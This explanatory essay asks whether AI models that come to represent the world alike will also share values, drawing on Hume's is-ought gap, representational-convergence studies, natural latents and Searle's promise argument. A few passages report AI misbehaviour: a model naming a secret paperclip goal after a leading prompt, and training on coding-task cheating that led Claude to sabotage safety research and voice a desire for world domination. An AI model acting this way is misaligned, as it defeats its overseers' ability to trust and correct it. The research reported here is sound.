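# The is-ought gap and whether AI models that represent the world alike will share values

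## The claim that shared representations lead to shared values

In 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that premises about what is the case do not by themselves yield a conclusion about what ought to be. Moral philosophers still disagree about how much this is-ought gap rules out. Some researchers hold that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, because they are all learning about the same world. One might then expect them to end up with similar values as well. That inference seems to cross from "is" to "ought", but if it is sound, the people who build AI systems may have less say over those systems' values than they suppose.

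### Pretraining and post-training

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they give the network the opening of a document, such as a news article, a forum thread or a piece of code, and have it predict what comes next. They then adjust the weights slightly so that the network assigns a higher probability to the actual continuation. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly.

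Continuing a text plausibly can require a model to calculate or to represent what characters want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model cannot correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some procedure for multiplying. In a more relevant example, a base model from the AI company Anthropic completed a story in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. In the model's ending, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs to represent what Linda and David each want, but there is no reason to think the model has either wish itself.

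Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers adjust the model's weights using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues propose that this mostly refines one of the many characters the base model can already simulate, though they do not claim that this account is complete. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same work, lists as an open question whether post-training also gives a system goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text.

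### Representations and kernels

When a model processes a word or a picture, each of its artificial neurons takes on a level of activation. The ordered list of these levels, called a vector, is the model's representation of that input. Researchers compare two models by checking whether inputs with similar vectors in one also have similar vectors in the other. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University describes this as "measuring the similarity of similarities". Comparing the vectors number by number would be pointless, because the twelfth neuron in one network doesn't correspond to the twelfth in another.

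The formal version comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A representation is a function *f* that assigns a vector *f*(*x*) to each input *x*. Its kernel is the table of similarities between every pair of inputs:

K(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A simple example with two neurons per model shows why the kernel is useful.

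| | dog | cat | jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Model B | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |

In both models, the similarity is 8 between dog and cat, 2 between cat and jellyfish, and 1 between dog and jellyfish, even though the vectors look unrelated. The kernels are therefore identical, so for the purposes of this research the two models represent the animals in the same way.

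Real kernels never match exactly, so Huh and colleagues measure how much they overlap. For each input, they find the *k* inputs most similar to it in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by *k*. They then average over all inputs. If four of an input's ten most similar inputs are the same in both models, that input scores 0.4. Representational convergence means that this kind of agreement between different models grows as they become more capable.

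### Encoding an evaluation and holding one

An anthropologist who spends two years in a village where a man must never eat in front of his mother-in-law could learn to predict which meals will give offence, how serious the offence will be and who will do the scolding, perhaps better than the village teenagers can. She could learn all this without adopting the rule herself, and still see nothing wrong with her husband having lunch with her mother when she returns home.

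A person can understand a taboo very well without being inclined to uphold it. The same distinction applies to AI models. An evaluative representation is a model's encoding of how people evaluate things, whether or not the model acts on it. An evaluative disposition is the model's own tendency to prefer, recommend or pursue some outcomes over others.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) gives evidence that language models represent moral concerns. It searched the OLMo models, a family from the research institute Ai2, for directions in activation space that correspond to concerns such as care and sanctity. The average cosine between these directions was 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For a set of non-moral concepts built in the same way, the average was 0.013. So the models encode something common to moral concerns while still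 keeping them distinct, and they learned this from the statistics of text. The cosines don't show whether any of this would affect what an OLMo model recommends.

Comparing kernels cannot settle it either, because two models with identical kernels can have opposed preferences. In the toy case, multiplying every number in Model A's table by −1 leaves every inner product the same. If one direction in a model's activations leads its later layers to recommend an action, and the opposite direction does so in a second model, the two could have identical kernels, with theft close to fraud and far from charity in both, and still give opposite advice. What a model does with a vector depends on the layers that come after it.

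A model's fluent account of a value is poor evidence that the value governs its choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the values that ten language models declared on a standard questionnaire with the values that their choices expressed in concrete scenarios. The models agreed closely with one another on both measures, but their declared values corresponded only weakly to the ones they acted on. The 47 human participants showed the same mismatch.

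### Hume's observation

The is-ought gap takes its name from the closing passage of Book 3, Part 1, Section 1 of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume remarks that every moral system he has met begins with ordinary reasoning about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not", and then shifts without notice to "ought". He asks for an explanation of what seems to him inconceivable, "how this new relation can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*). For instance, the fact that a drug relieves pain does not entail that a doctor ought to prescribe it. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that doctors ought to relieve pain, which already contains an "ought".

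Earlier in the same section, Hume makes a different point about motivation. He argues that moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone, because they can influence what people do and reason alone cannot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the Influence Argument. It may be the more relevant of the two points for AI models, because the worry is more that a well-informed model will be indifferent despite all its information than that it will commit a fallacy.

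People who expect shared representations to lead to shared values can also draw on Hume. He writes that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you will not find the vice in it until you look inside yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. But he calls that feeling a matter of fact, and if it is, a predictive model can learn about it.

### The extension argument

The inference from shared representations to shared values, or extension argument for short, runs in five steps:

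1. Capable models converge in how they represent what their data are about.
2. Human evaluations are part of what the data are about.
3. So capable models converge in how they represent human evaluations.
4. A model that represents an evaluation comes to hold it.
5. So capable models converge in values.

Step (1) is close to Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations are converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. The natural abstraction hypothesis similarly holds that the world has high-level summaries that many kinds of learner will find and use. Neither hypothesis is settled. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that the university's scientists have found a more nuanced picture than the Platonic hypothesis originally proposed, and Quanta Magazine notes that strong models trained on the same data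 may agree because they have all learned its quirks.

Step (2) needs little argument for models trained on text. People often call things good or bad in product reviews, court rulings, apologies and gossip, and a model that could not predict those judgments would predict the text badly. The step is less obvious for a model trained only on something like protein structures.

Step (3) follows if the convergence in step (1) extends to everything that the data are about. This is a larger assumption than it looks, because models might agree closely on dogs and much less on fairness. People also disagree about fairness, so capable models would converge on an accurate picture of that disagreement, which would not settle which side to take.

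The argument depends mostly on step (4), the move from representing an evaluation to holding it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends this step directly. It argues that a language model builds its answer piece by piece, and each piece has to be plausible in context. In human writing, plausible continuations are both factually sensible and normatively acceptable, so the process that selects them does not separate knowledge from values. On this account, a language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will draw on knowledge of machinery and materials, but it will never suggest feeding human flesh into the factory. The paper puts the probability of that suggestion at zero.

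Zero is too strong, because human writing also contains murderers, con men and fictional machines bent on conquest, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue their lines too. Marks and colleagues asked the model Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with words to the effect that it must not reveal its secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips. They think it very unlikely that training had rewarded any such aim, and more likely that the model drew on a stock villain from stories about AI. Naming this goal is far from planning to process people, and the model did so only after a leading prompt. Still, the case shows that plausibility in context favours decent values only where the context calls for a decent character. The example of Linda and David raises a milder form of the same problem for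 step (4), since the model represents what both of them want but cannot hold both wishes as its own.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights) and found that they agreed mainly in how they took in their inputs. The agreement did not extend to the computations that turn an input into a decision. The tests concerned reasoning, not values. If the same is true of values, though, models could satisfy step (3) without satisfying step (5).

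John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* comes closest to a published version of the whole argument. Wentworth observes that networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal marker for "tree", perhaps a single neuron or direction. He expects the same for human values, and gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will contain a simple encoding of them. If they do, he gives a 10% to 20% chance that a system trained further on human feedback would use that encoding as its target, so the combined chance is roughly one in ten. His main fear is that people will keep whichever systems appear to behave well, and so select for the appearance of good behavior. These estimates are one person's guesses from before chat assistants existed, but they place the difficulty at the same step as the argument does, between having a representation and acting on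 it.

### Who accepts which steps

There are three competing views. The first is that facts do not determine values. Its defenders can accept steps (1) to (3), since a model might understand humans perfectly without sharing their values. They reject step (4), so step (5) does not follow. Many of them also accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

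The second view is that human evaluation is itself a pattern in the data. Its proponents accept steps (1) to (3) and consider step (3) the important result. They disagree about step (4). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* comes close to fully accepting it for language models, while Wentworth considers it unlikely. Those who accept step (5) do so only for models that learn from human data.

Those who hold the third view think that the world itself favours some values, and they accept step (5) without that restriction. They don't need step (2) as it stands, because they think a capable enough mind would reach certain values by thinking about its situation, whether or not anyone had shown it human opinions. They still have to explain why reaching a value would move such a mind to act. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *preliminary evidence for value convergence in ai models*, defends the related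 claim that enough reasoning ability makes shared values possible. Its author asked five models, twenty times each, whether a mining company should use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. By the author's grading, the share of runs that rejected the plan for the aliens' sake rose from 50% for the weakest model to 80% for one of the stronger ones; the strongest refused to answer. The author admits that post-training may have produced the pattern. With only one scenario and one grader, the result illustrates the view but is very little evidence for it.

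Even if models' values are converging, it matters in practice which of these views is right. If the world is the cause, similar values would arise whatever developers did, even if they were careless. If shared human data are the cause, the agreement depends on choices about training, and different choices could undo it. Anthropic gives an example of how small a change in training can be enough. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but that desire did not appear when the trainers explicitly asked for the cheating.

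Agreement among today's language models cannot show which of the two explanations is correct. The ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* gave nearly the same answers, but they had all learned from human writing, so both explanations predict that result. The LessWrong author suggests repeating the mining test on a model without post-training. That would remove the human influence of post-training, but not the larger influence of the text the model learned from.

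## Why capable models may come to represent the world alike

The extension argument starts from the claim that capable models converge in how they represent what their data are about. Huh and colleagues support this claim with an argument that training should make models' representations more alike, a proof for an idealised world, and measurements of real models. The proof is sound under its assumptions, but as of October 2026 researchers still disagree about the measurements and about what the models would be converging on.

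### Three pressures toward a shared representation

Training is a search for weights that give a low average error on the training data. Huh and colleagues think three features of this search increasingly limit how much models can differ.

The first reason is the number of tasks. A model that only has to tell cats from dogs could rely on the ears, the snout or even the background, since dogs are photographed outdoors more often. If it must also estimate the animal's weight and predict what it will do when the doorbell rings, most representations built on those cues stop working. Every extra task or piece of data adds a constraint, and fewer representations satisfy all of the constraints than satisfy some of them. Predicting text involves a very large number of tasks, because the next word might complete a sum, a recipe or an insult. The pressure towards a shared representation is weaker for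 specialised systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures and a program for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common, because a narrow task allows shortcuts.

A network's size also affects how it represents the world. Suppose a single representation is best for a given kind of training. Small networks may be unable to express it, so each learns a different approximation. Larger networks can express a wider range of functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best representation, even if their designs differ.

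The third pressure is simplicity bias. Huh and colleagues argue that networks tend to find simple fits to the data, even when they are large enough to fit it in complicated ways of their own. This is partly because developers often penalise large weights during training (weight decay), but networks seem to find simple fits even without a penalty. If the bias grows with size, as Huh and colleagues propose, larger models will have fewer fits available to them.

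The bias toward simplicity may contribute more to this convergence than it first appears. Many networks compute their output by multiplying the representation by a final table of weights. If you double one entry of every representation and halve the weights that act on it, the kernel changes but every output stays the same, so more data or extra tasks could not favour either version.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested this on a very simple network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. They compared 48 pairs of separate training runs at each of several dataset sizes. Without weight decay, no pair met their standard for agreement at any dataset size, but with it, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. The problem was less severe in more realistic image networks, where all 96 pairs of runs agreed on which inputs were neighbours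 after training on 250,000 images without weight decay. Shi and colleagues had not predicted this.

### How pictures and words can lead to the same kernel

Huh and colleagues' central result concerns a world made up of a sequence of separate events, *z*. A camera turns each event into a picture, *x*, and a writer turns it into a piece of text, *y*. Both mappings are one-to-one, so each event always produces the same picture and the same text, and no two events share a picture or a text.

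Suppose that one event is a kettle boiling and another is someone pouring tea. Draw two moments that lie close together in time. The probability that the first shows the kettle and the second shows the tea is 0.2, and each event has a probability of 0.25 on its own. If the events had nothing to do with each other, the joint probability would be only 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual joint probability and this chance value:

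PMI(*z*, *z*′) = ln [P(*z*, *z*′) / (P(*z*) P(*z*′))] = ln (0.2 / 0.0625) = ln 3.2 ≈ 1.16

A PMI of zero means two events occur together as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

The models in the proof are contrastive learners. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Half are real pairs from nearby moments, and half are sham pairs whose members come from unrelated moments. It has to work out which are which, using only the inner product of the two vectors. The argument then has four steps:

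1. Real pairs occur with probability P(*x*, *x*′) and sham pairs with probability P(*x*) P(*x*′), so the odds that a given pair is real are the ratio of the two. For the kettle and the tea, the odds are 3.2 to 1.
2. Training moves the inner product toward the logarithm of these odds, which is the PMI, plus an offset. The training objective allows the offset to depend on *x*. But the inner product and the PMI both stay the same when *x* and *x*′ trade places, so the offset must be a constant, *c*. If the world is smooth enough for vectors to match the PMI exactly, then ⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)⟩ = PMI(*x*, *x*′) + *c*.
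3. Each event has exactly one picture, so the picture of the kettle turns up exactly as often as the kettle boils. The PMI between the two pictures is therefore also 1.16.
4. The same holds for the text, so the PMI between the two descriptions is 1.16 as well.

Writing *f* for the picture model, *g* for the text model and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for their constants, this gives

⟨*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)⟩ − *c*₁ = PMI(*z*, *z*′) = ⟨*g*(*y*), *g*(*y*′)⟩ − *c*₂

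The two models have the same kernel, apart from the constants, even though one was trained without text and the other without images.

The one-to-one condition is essential. Suppose that the writer uses "drink" both for pouring tea and for pouring juice, that juice also has a probability of 0.25, and that its joint probability with the kettle is only 0.01. The camera's PMI is still 1.16 for kettle and tea, and it is −1.83 for kettle and juice. The writer's PMI for kettle and "drink" is ln(0.21 / 0.125), or about 0.52, which matches neither.

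Pictures lose information too. A photograph can show a man riding off on a bicycle without showing whether he had the owner's permission. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no image conveys. They suggest that in such cases two models can align only as far as the information their inputs share. In a preliminary test, language models aligned better with vision models when the captions described the images in more detail.

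They also checked the result on real data about colours. They computed how often colours occur together in a collection of small photographs, and separately took language models' representations of colour words. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours as CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people.

A newer theory, presented in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), does not require the one-to-one condition. The researchers created artificial languages in which every sentence is generated from a hidden tree. The upper levels of the tree represent abstract content, and the lower levels represent vocabulary and surface grammar. Two languages could share the upper rules while differing completely in the lower ones. The best way to predict the next word in such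 a language is to infer the abstract content from the words so far, then follow the tree back down to a particular word.

Doshi and colleagues trained separate networks on the two languages and gave them translations of the same sentences. The networks were most alike in their middle layers, where the abstract content should be according to the theory. They were also more alike when the languages shared more levels. An OLMo model showed the same pattern across its layers when it processed English sentences and their Polish translations. On this account, models can share part of their structure without reaching an identical kernel.

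### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training method and data. They grouped the models by how well they performed on standard visual tasks, then measured how similar the models within each group were. The strong models formed a tight cluster, while the weak ones differed in many ways.

They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. They again measured the overlap between nearest neighbours, this time using the ten nearest to each image and the ten nearest to its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with vision models, and those that aligned more closely also tended to do better on tests of common sense and arithmetic. But the highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

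With 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance alone would give any two layers a score of about 0.01. A score of 0.16 is well above that, but it still means that more than eight of the ten neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. They also noted that researchers favour designs that suit the available hardware and often set out to build systems that resemble people. Both habits could make models more alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

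### What the 2026 studies left standing

Larger models can also get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The first is width, because some similarity measures give higher scores to longer vectors, including random ones. The second is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to produce a high score by luck.

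To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times, found the score that about 95% of the shuffled runs fell below, and counted only the part of the real score above it.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole kernels rather than only nearest neighbours, and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Further tests showed that agreement on which inputs were close together increased with capability, but agreement on how far apart they were did not. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

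You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore used a global measure that ignores distances, the overlap between models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. This overlap remained after the correction and generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened at both the local and the global scale. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, even across the whole dataset, but much less on the distances between them.

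In October 2026, Shi and colleagues challenged both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so the tree is mostly another measure of local agreement.

They also found that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for the search over layers could have made the CKA trend disappear. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When Shi and colleagues chose a layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

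Their results also offer little support for the original hypothesis, because a routine choice about data preparation can reverse the trend towards greater similarity in larger models. For the BLOOMZ family, they replaced Huh and colleagues' way of preparing the vectors, which clips extreme values, with simple rescaling. At the middle layer, the correlation between size and CKA changed from 0.70 to −1.00. The correlation for neighbour overlap, the measure that had seemed most secure, changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Some of these swings may be luck, since each family contains only a handful of models and LLaMA-1 contributed only three sizes.

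The measured overlap between models also depends on the number of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues' *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on much larger test sets, unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion. Koepke and colleagues infer that the shared structure is coarse. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 images to 16,384, the median overlap among ten neighbours similarly dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of this to the test getting harder. The ten nearest neighbours among 256 images might all be dogs, but among 16,384 they might all be wet spaniels, and two models that both group dogs together can still differ in how they arrange spaniels.

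*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a reason why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. It proposes that each object has a small set of attributes, which are the same for every model, and that a model's vector for the object is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for those attributes. A dog shares many attributes with a cat, such as being furry, four-legged and kept as a pet, but few with a jellyfish, so its vector will be closer to the cat's in any model that gives each attribute a reasonable weight. How much closer depends on the weights, which vary with the model's design and training.

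Bangachev and colleagues also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones, presumably because models have more examples of common words to learn from. If this holds for moral vocabulary, models should agree more about stealing than about simony, the sale of church offices.

The evidence therefore suggests that more capable models of images and text are more alike in which things they represent as similar, at least at a coarse scale and under the most common measures. This is a weaker claim than convergence on a single shared kernel. That much similarity might be enough to place theft near fraud in every capable model, but finer moral distinctions would require the models to match at a finer scale.

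### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about both the world and learning. Under the hypothesis, different learners would settle on the same high-level summaries because these capture what is useful for prediction and leave out much of the detail. Since making the estimates about alignment by default discussed in the previous section, Wentworth has worked on a precise definition of such a summary, which he calls a natural latent.

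Imagine a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. One person watches the first thousand tosses and another watches the next thousand. Call the two batches *X*₁ and *X*₂, and call the summary Λ. A natural latent has to meet two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither batch tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
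- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either batch alone.

The coin's bias satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If you know that the bias is 70%, watching the first batch won't help you predict the second. Either batch alone is also enough to estimate the bias closely. A complete record of all two thousand tosses satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because nobody can reconstruct it from half the tosses. The fact that coins are round trivially satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because it tells you nothing about the bias.

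The two conditions explain why different learners should find the same summary. Suppose one learner uses the summary Λ, another uses Λ′, and both summaries meet the conditions exactly. Redundancy means that *X*₁ alone fixes Λ′, and so does *X*₂. Mediation means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known. Λ′ therefore cannot vary once Λ is known, because any variation would show up in both *X*₁ and *X*₂ and make them dependent. So Λ fixes Λ′, and by the same reasoning Λ′ fixes Λ, which means each learner could translate the other's summary into its own. Wentworth's results extend this to summaries that meet the conditions only approximately.

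This is a stronger kind of agreement than a high similarity score, but it is conditional. The proof doesn't show that the world is full of natural latents, or that a neural network will use the ones that exist. It also assumes a way of dividing the world into parts. The coin's two batches are an obvious choice, but the parts are less obvious for a concept such as friendship. To apply the result to human values, someone would need to say which observations count as the parts, and then show that each of them reveals the same value.

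### Reality or human data

Huh and colleagues name their hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for the real world. In their analogy, training data are the shadows, and capable models are supposed to recover the objects that cast them. *Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence and the mathematics but denies that this picture follows from them. The kernel in the proof matches a statistic about how often things occur together in whatever process generated the data.

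For today's models, people are a large part of that process. They aim the cameras and decide what to write about. Sharks appear alongside bitten swimmers far more often in newspapers than in the sea, so a text model with a perfect PMI kernel would capture how often the two occur together in newspapers, not in the sea. Similarly, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to reflect them, and more accurately.

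The colour experiment fits this reading too. Pictures and text both led to the arrangement of human colour vision. People design cameras to record the light human eyes detect, and they name the colours they can tell apart, so the agreement may reflect human vision rather than a structure in the world that lies behind both. A species that saw ultraviolet light would have different photographs and different words, and its models might learn a different arrangement.

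Adding more kinds of data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would broaden what models learn about, but people would still have chosen the instruments, the resolution and what to measure. There may also be no single representation that suits every scale. Physicists describe atoms and oceans with different theories, and the links between those theories are often messy. Similarly, the categories that help with photographs of kitchens might not help a model trained mainly on particle collisions very much.

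Another explanation of convergence needs no reality beyond the data. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* treats training as Bayesian learning, in which a model starts with a range of possible weights and shifts probability toward those that fit the data. As the data grow, the probability concentrates on the weights that best approximate the distribution the data came from. Two models that are flexible enough and learn from similar data end up computing the same function, and the paper derives their aligned representations from that. It also proves that models with different abilities to approximate the distribution will learn different representations, and that more data will drive those representations further apart. So the account predicts agreement among strong models, but not among models in general. It leaves open whether strong models that learned from very different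 data would agree.

The convergence may not be only about people, since they choose what data to collect but don't determine everything the data show. One test is which shared structures would still appear if someone other than humans had collected the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* calls the leap to a Platonic reality unjustified and proposes ways to separate invariant structures from those that arise because all the data come from human conditions on Earth. Models would probably still learn that solid objects continue to exist when they pass behind a wall. They probably wouldn't learn the difference between a weed and a flower, which depends on what gardeners want. If human values are more like the difference between weeds and flowers, capable models might all represent them, but only because people put them in the data.

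A further, philosophical objection concerns what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose some state in your brain occurs whenever you see a dog, but also when you see a horse in poor light. One could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is never wrong. The state's correlation with what is in front of you doesn't show which description is right. Comparing kernels likewise shows that two models organise their inputs alike, but not what either model's states stand for.

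Landau and Keren think the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses those states. Models can differ in this even when their representations match, as *Convergence Without Understanding* found for reasoning. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits the modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Models that learn from physical calculations instead of photographs and text offer a partial test, because human opinions don't affect the forces between atoms. Shi and colleagues describe two studies of models that predict how atoms interact. One compared representations averaged over whole structures and found strong alignment between two well-known model families. The other compared representations of individual atoms in crystals and found that the models almost never agreed on which atoms were most alike. The studies used different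 measures and different data, so the conflict may come from the methods, and nobody has yet run both comparisons on the same samples.

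## The view that facts leave values open

On the first of the three views, capable models could pursue entirely different things even if Huh and colleagues were completely right and all of those models ended up with the same kernel and the same forecasts. Defenders of this view therefore reject step (4) of the extension argument, the move from representing an evaluation to holding it. Hume's gap is the best-known reason to reject that step, but it supports less than people often assume. The stronger reasons concern what training on predictions can and cannot correct.

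### What logic rules out

Premises entail a conclusion if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false. Philosophers call Hume's claim about "is" and "ought" Hume's Law. Normative statements are statements about what ought to be.

In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior showed that the law fails if you take it at face value. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out Prior's argument as a dilemma. Tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If that statement is normative, Prior has derived a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, then combining it with the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a normative conclusion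 from two non-normative premises.

Facts about tea can't establish who ought to be shot, so logicians have looked for a version of the law that survives Prior's trick. Pigden's version, from 1989, relies on the idea that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that wasn't already in the premises. In the first argument, you can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument is just as valid, so the moral words make no difference to its validity. In the second, changing the moral words in the premise alone would make the argument invalid, so one of its premises was moral after all. Pigden proved that any moral term that appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument can be replaced in this way without making the argument invalid.

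His proof treats "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, objects that this leaves out logics in which "ought" has rules of its own, such as the rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Her version allows for them. Picture every way the world could go, with a gold star on at least one of them to mark the worlds that meet the right standards. "Jones ought to pay" is true if Jones pays in every starred world. Now move the stars and leave everything else alone. A statement is normative if moving the stars can turn it from true to false, and descriptive if it can't. Russell's theorem then runs as follows:

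Descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the conclusion is true under every placement of the stars in every case where the premises are true.

The proof assumes that the exception doesn't apply. Then there is a case in which the premises are true and some way of moving the stars makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the move. Since the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, they don't entail it.

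Neither of Prior's arguments is a counterexample to this version. The first falls under the exception, since the either-or statement is true wherever the stars are, as long as the English drink tea. In the second, the premises taken together are normative, because moving the stars can make them false.

The exception also covers some more serious arguments. If "ought" implies "can", then the fact that a surgeon cannot be in two hospitals at once entails that she has no obligation to be. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, argues that Hume's Law is false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". He was commenting on an earlier proof. In Russell's later system, the inference is valid but falls under the exception, since anything that happens in every possible world happens in every starred one. But an obligation to do what will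 happen anyway doesn't give anyone much guidance. Facts can rule out options, but as long as two courses of action remain possible, no description of the facts entails that you ought to take one and not the other.

Pigden cautions that this result doesn't rule out moral facts. The same theorem shows that statements about the past don't entail statements about the future, and nobody concludes that statements about the future can't be true. Hume's Law therefore doesn't by itself favour the first view over the third.

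### Searle's promise

The best-known attempt to cross the gap openly is by Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. It begins with a fact about what somebody said and ends with what he ought to do:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith.
3. Jones put himself under an obligation to pay Smith.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith.
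5. Jones ought to pay Smith.

Searle adds premises to connect the steps and argues that none of them has to be moral. Getting from (1) to (2) takes ordinary facts, such as that Jones speaks English and isn't acting in a play. Getting from (2) to (3) takes only the meaning of "promise", since promising just is putting yourself under an obligation. The last two moves hold if other things are equal, meaning that Smith hasn't let Jones off and Jones has no more pressing duty.

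An early reply was that "other things are equal" is already a moral premise, because it means that there is no good moral reason for Jones not to pay. Searle answered that he could move the clause into the conclusion, so that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal, and this would still be an "ought". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought: Logic, Promises and the Duke of Wellington*, agrees that the reply fails for this reason.

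He thinks a different reply, from the philosopher R. M. Hare, succeeds. Promising is an institution with rules, like a game, and you can understand the rules without accepting that they bind you. William Godwin did so in 1793, arguing that if what you promised to do is right, you should do it because it is right, and if it is wrong, you shouldn't do it, so the promise makes no difference. Godwin may have been mistaken, but he knew what a promise was. If someone who understands the word "promise" can deny that promises bind, its meaning alone cannot get Searle from (2) to (5).

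Pigden makes the point with duelling. In 1829 Lord Winchelsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting to bring in Catholicism and wouldn't apologise, so Wellington challenged him to a duel. We can argue, by the same steps as Searle, that the challenge obliged Winchelsea to fight or apologise, and that he therefore ought to have done one or the other. Most people today would accept only that he ought to have done so according to the rules of duelling. Pigden thinks that Searle has likewise shown only that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. To remove that qualification, Searle would need the moral premise that people ought to follow those rules.

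Searle later answered that the cases differ because an obligation requires consent, which Jones had given and Winchelsea had not. Pigden replies that people have often recognised obligations they never agreed to, such as those of children to their parents.

Searle had also considered an anthropologist who repeats all five steps while reporting on the customs of the English-speaking peoples. She would conclude only that, according to them, Jones ought to pay. Searle thought this was irrelevant, because the existence of a detached version doesn't make the original argument invalid. Flew (1964) disagreed in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*. He argued that someone who uses the word "promise" without reservation has already accepted the institution of promising, and that this acceptance takes the argument from the description to the norm.

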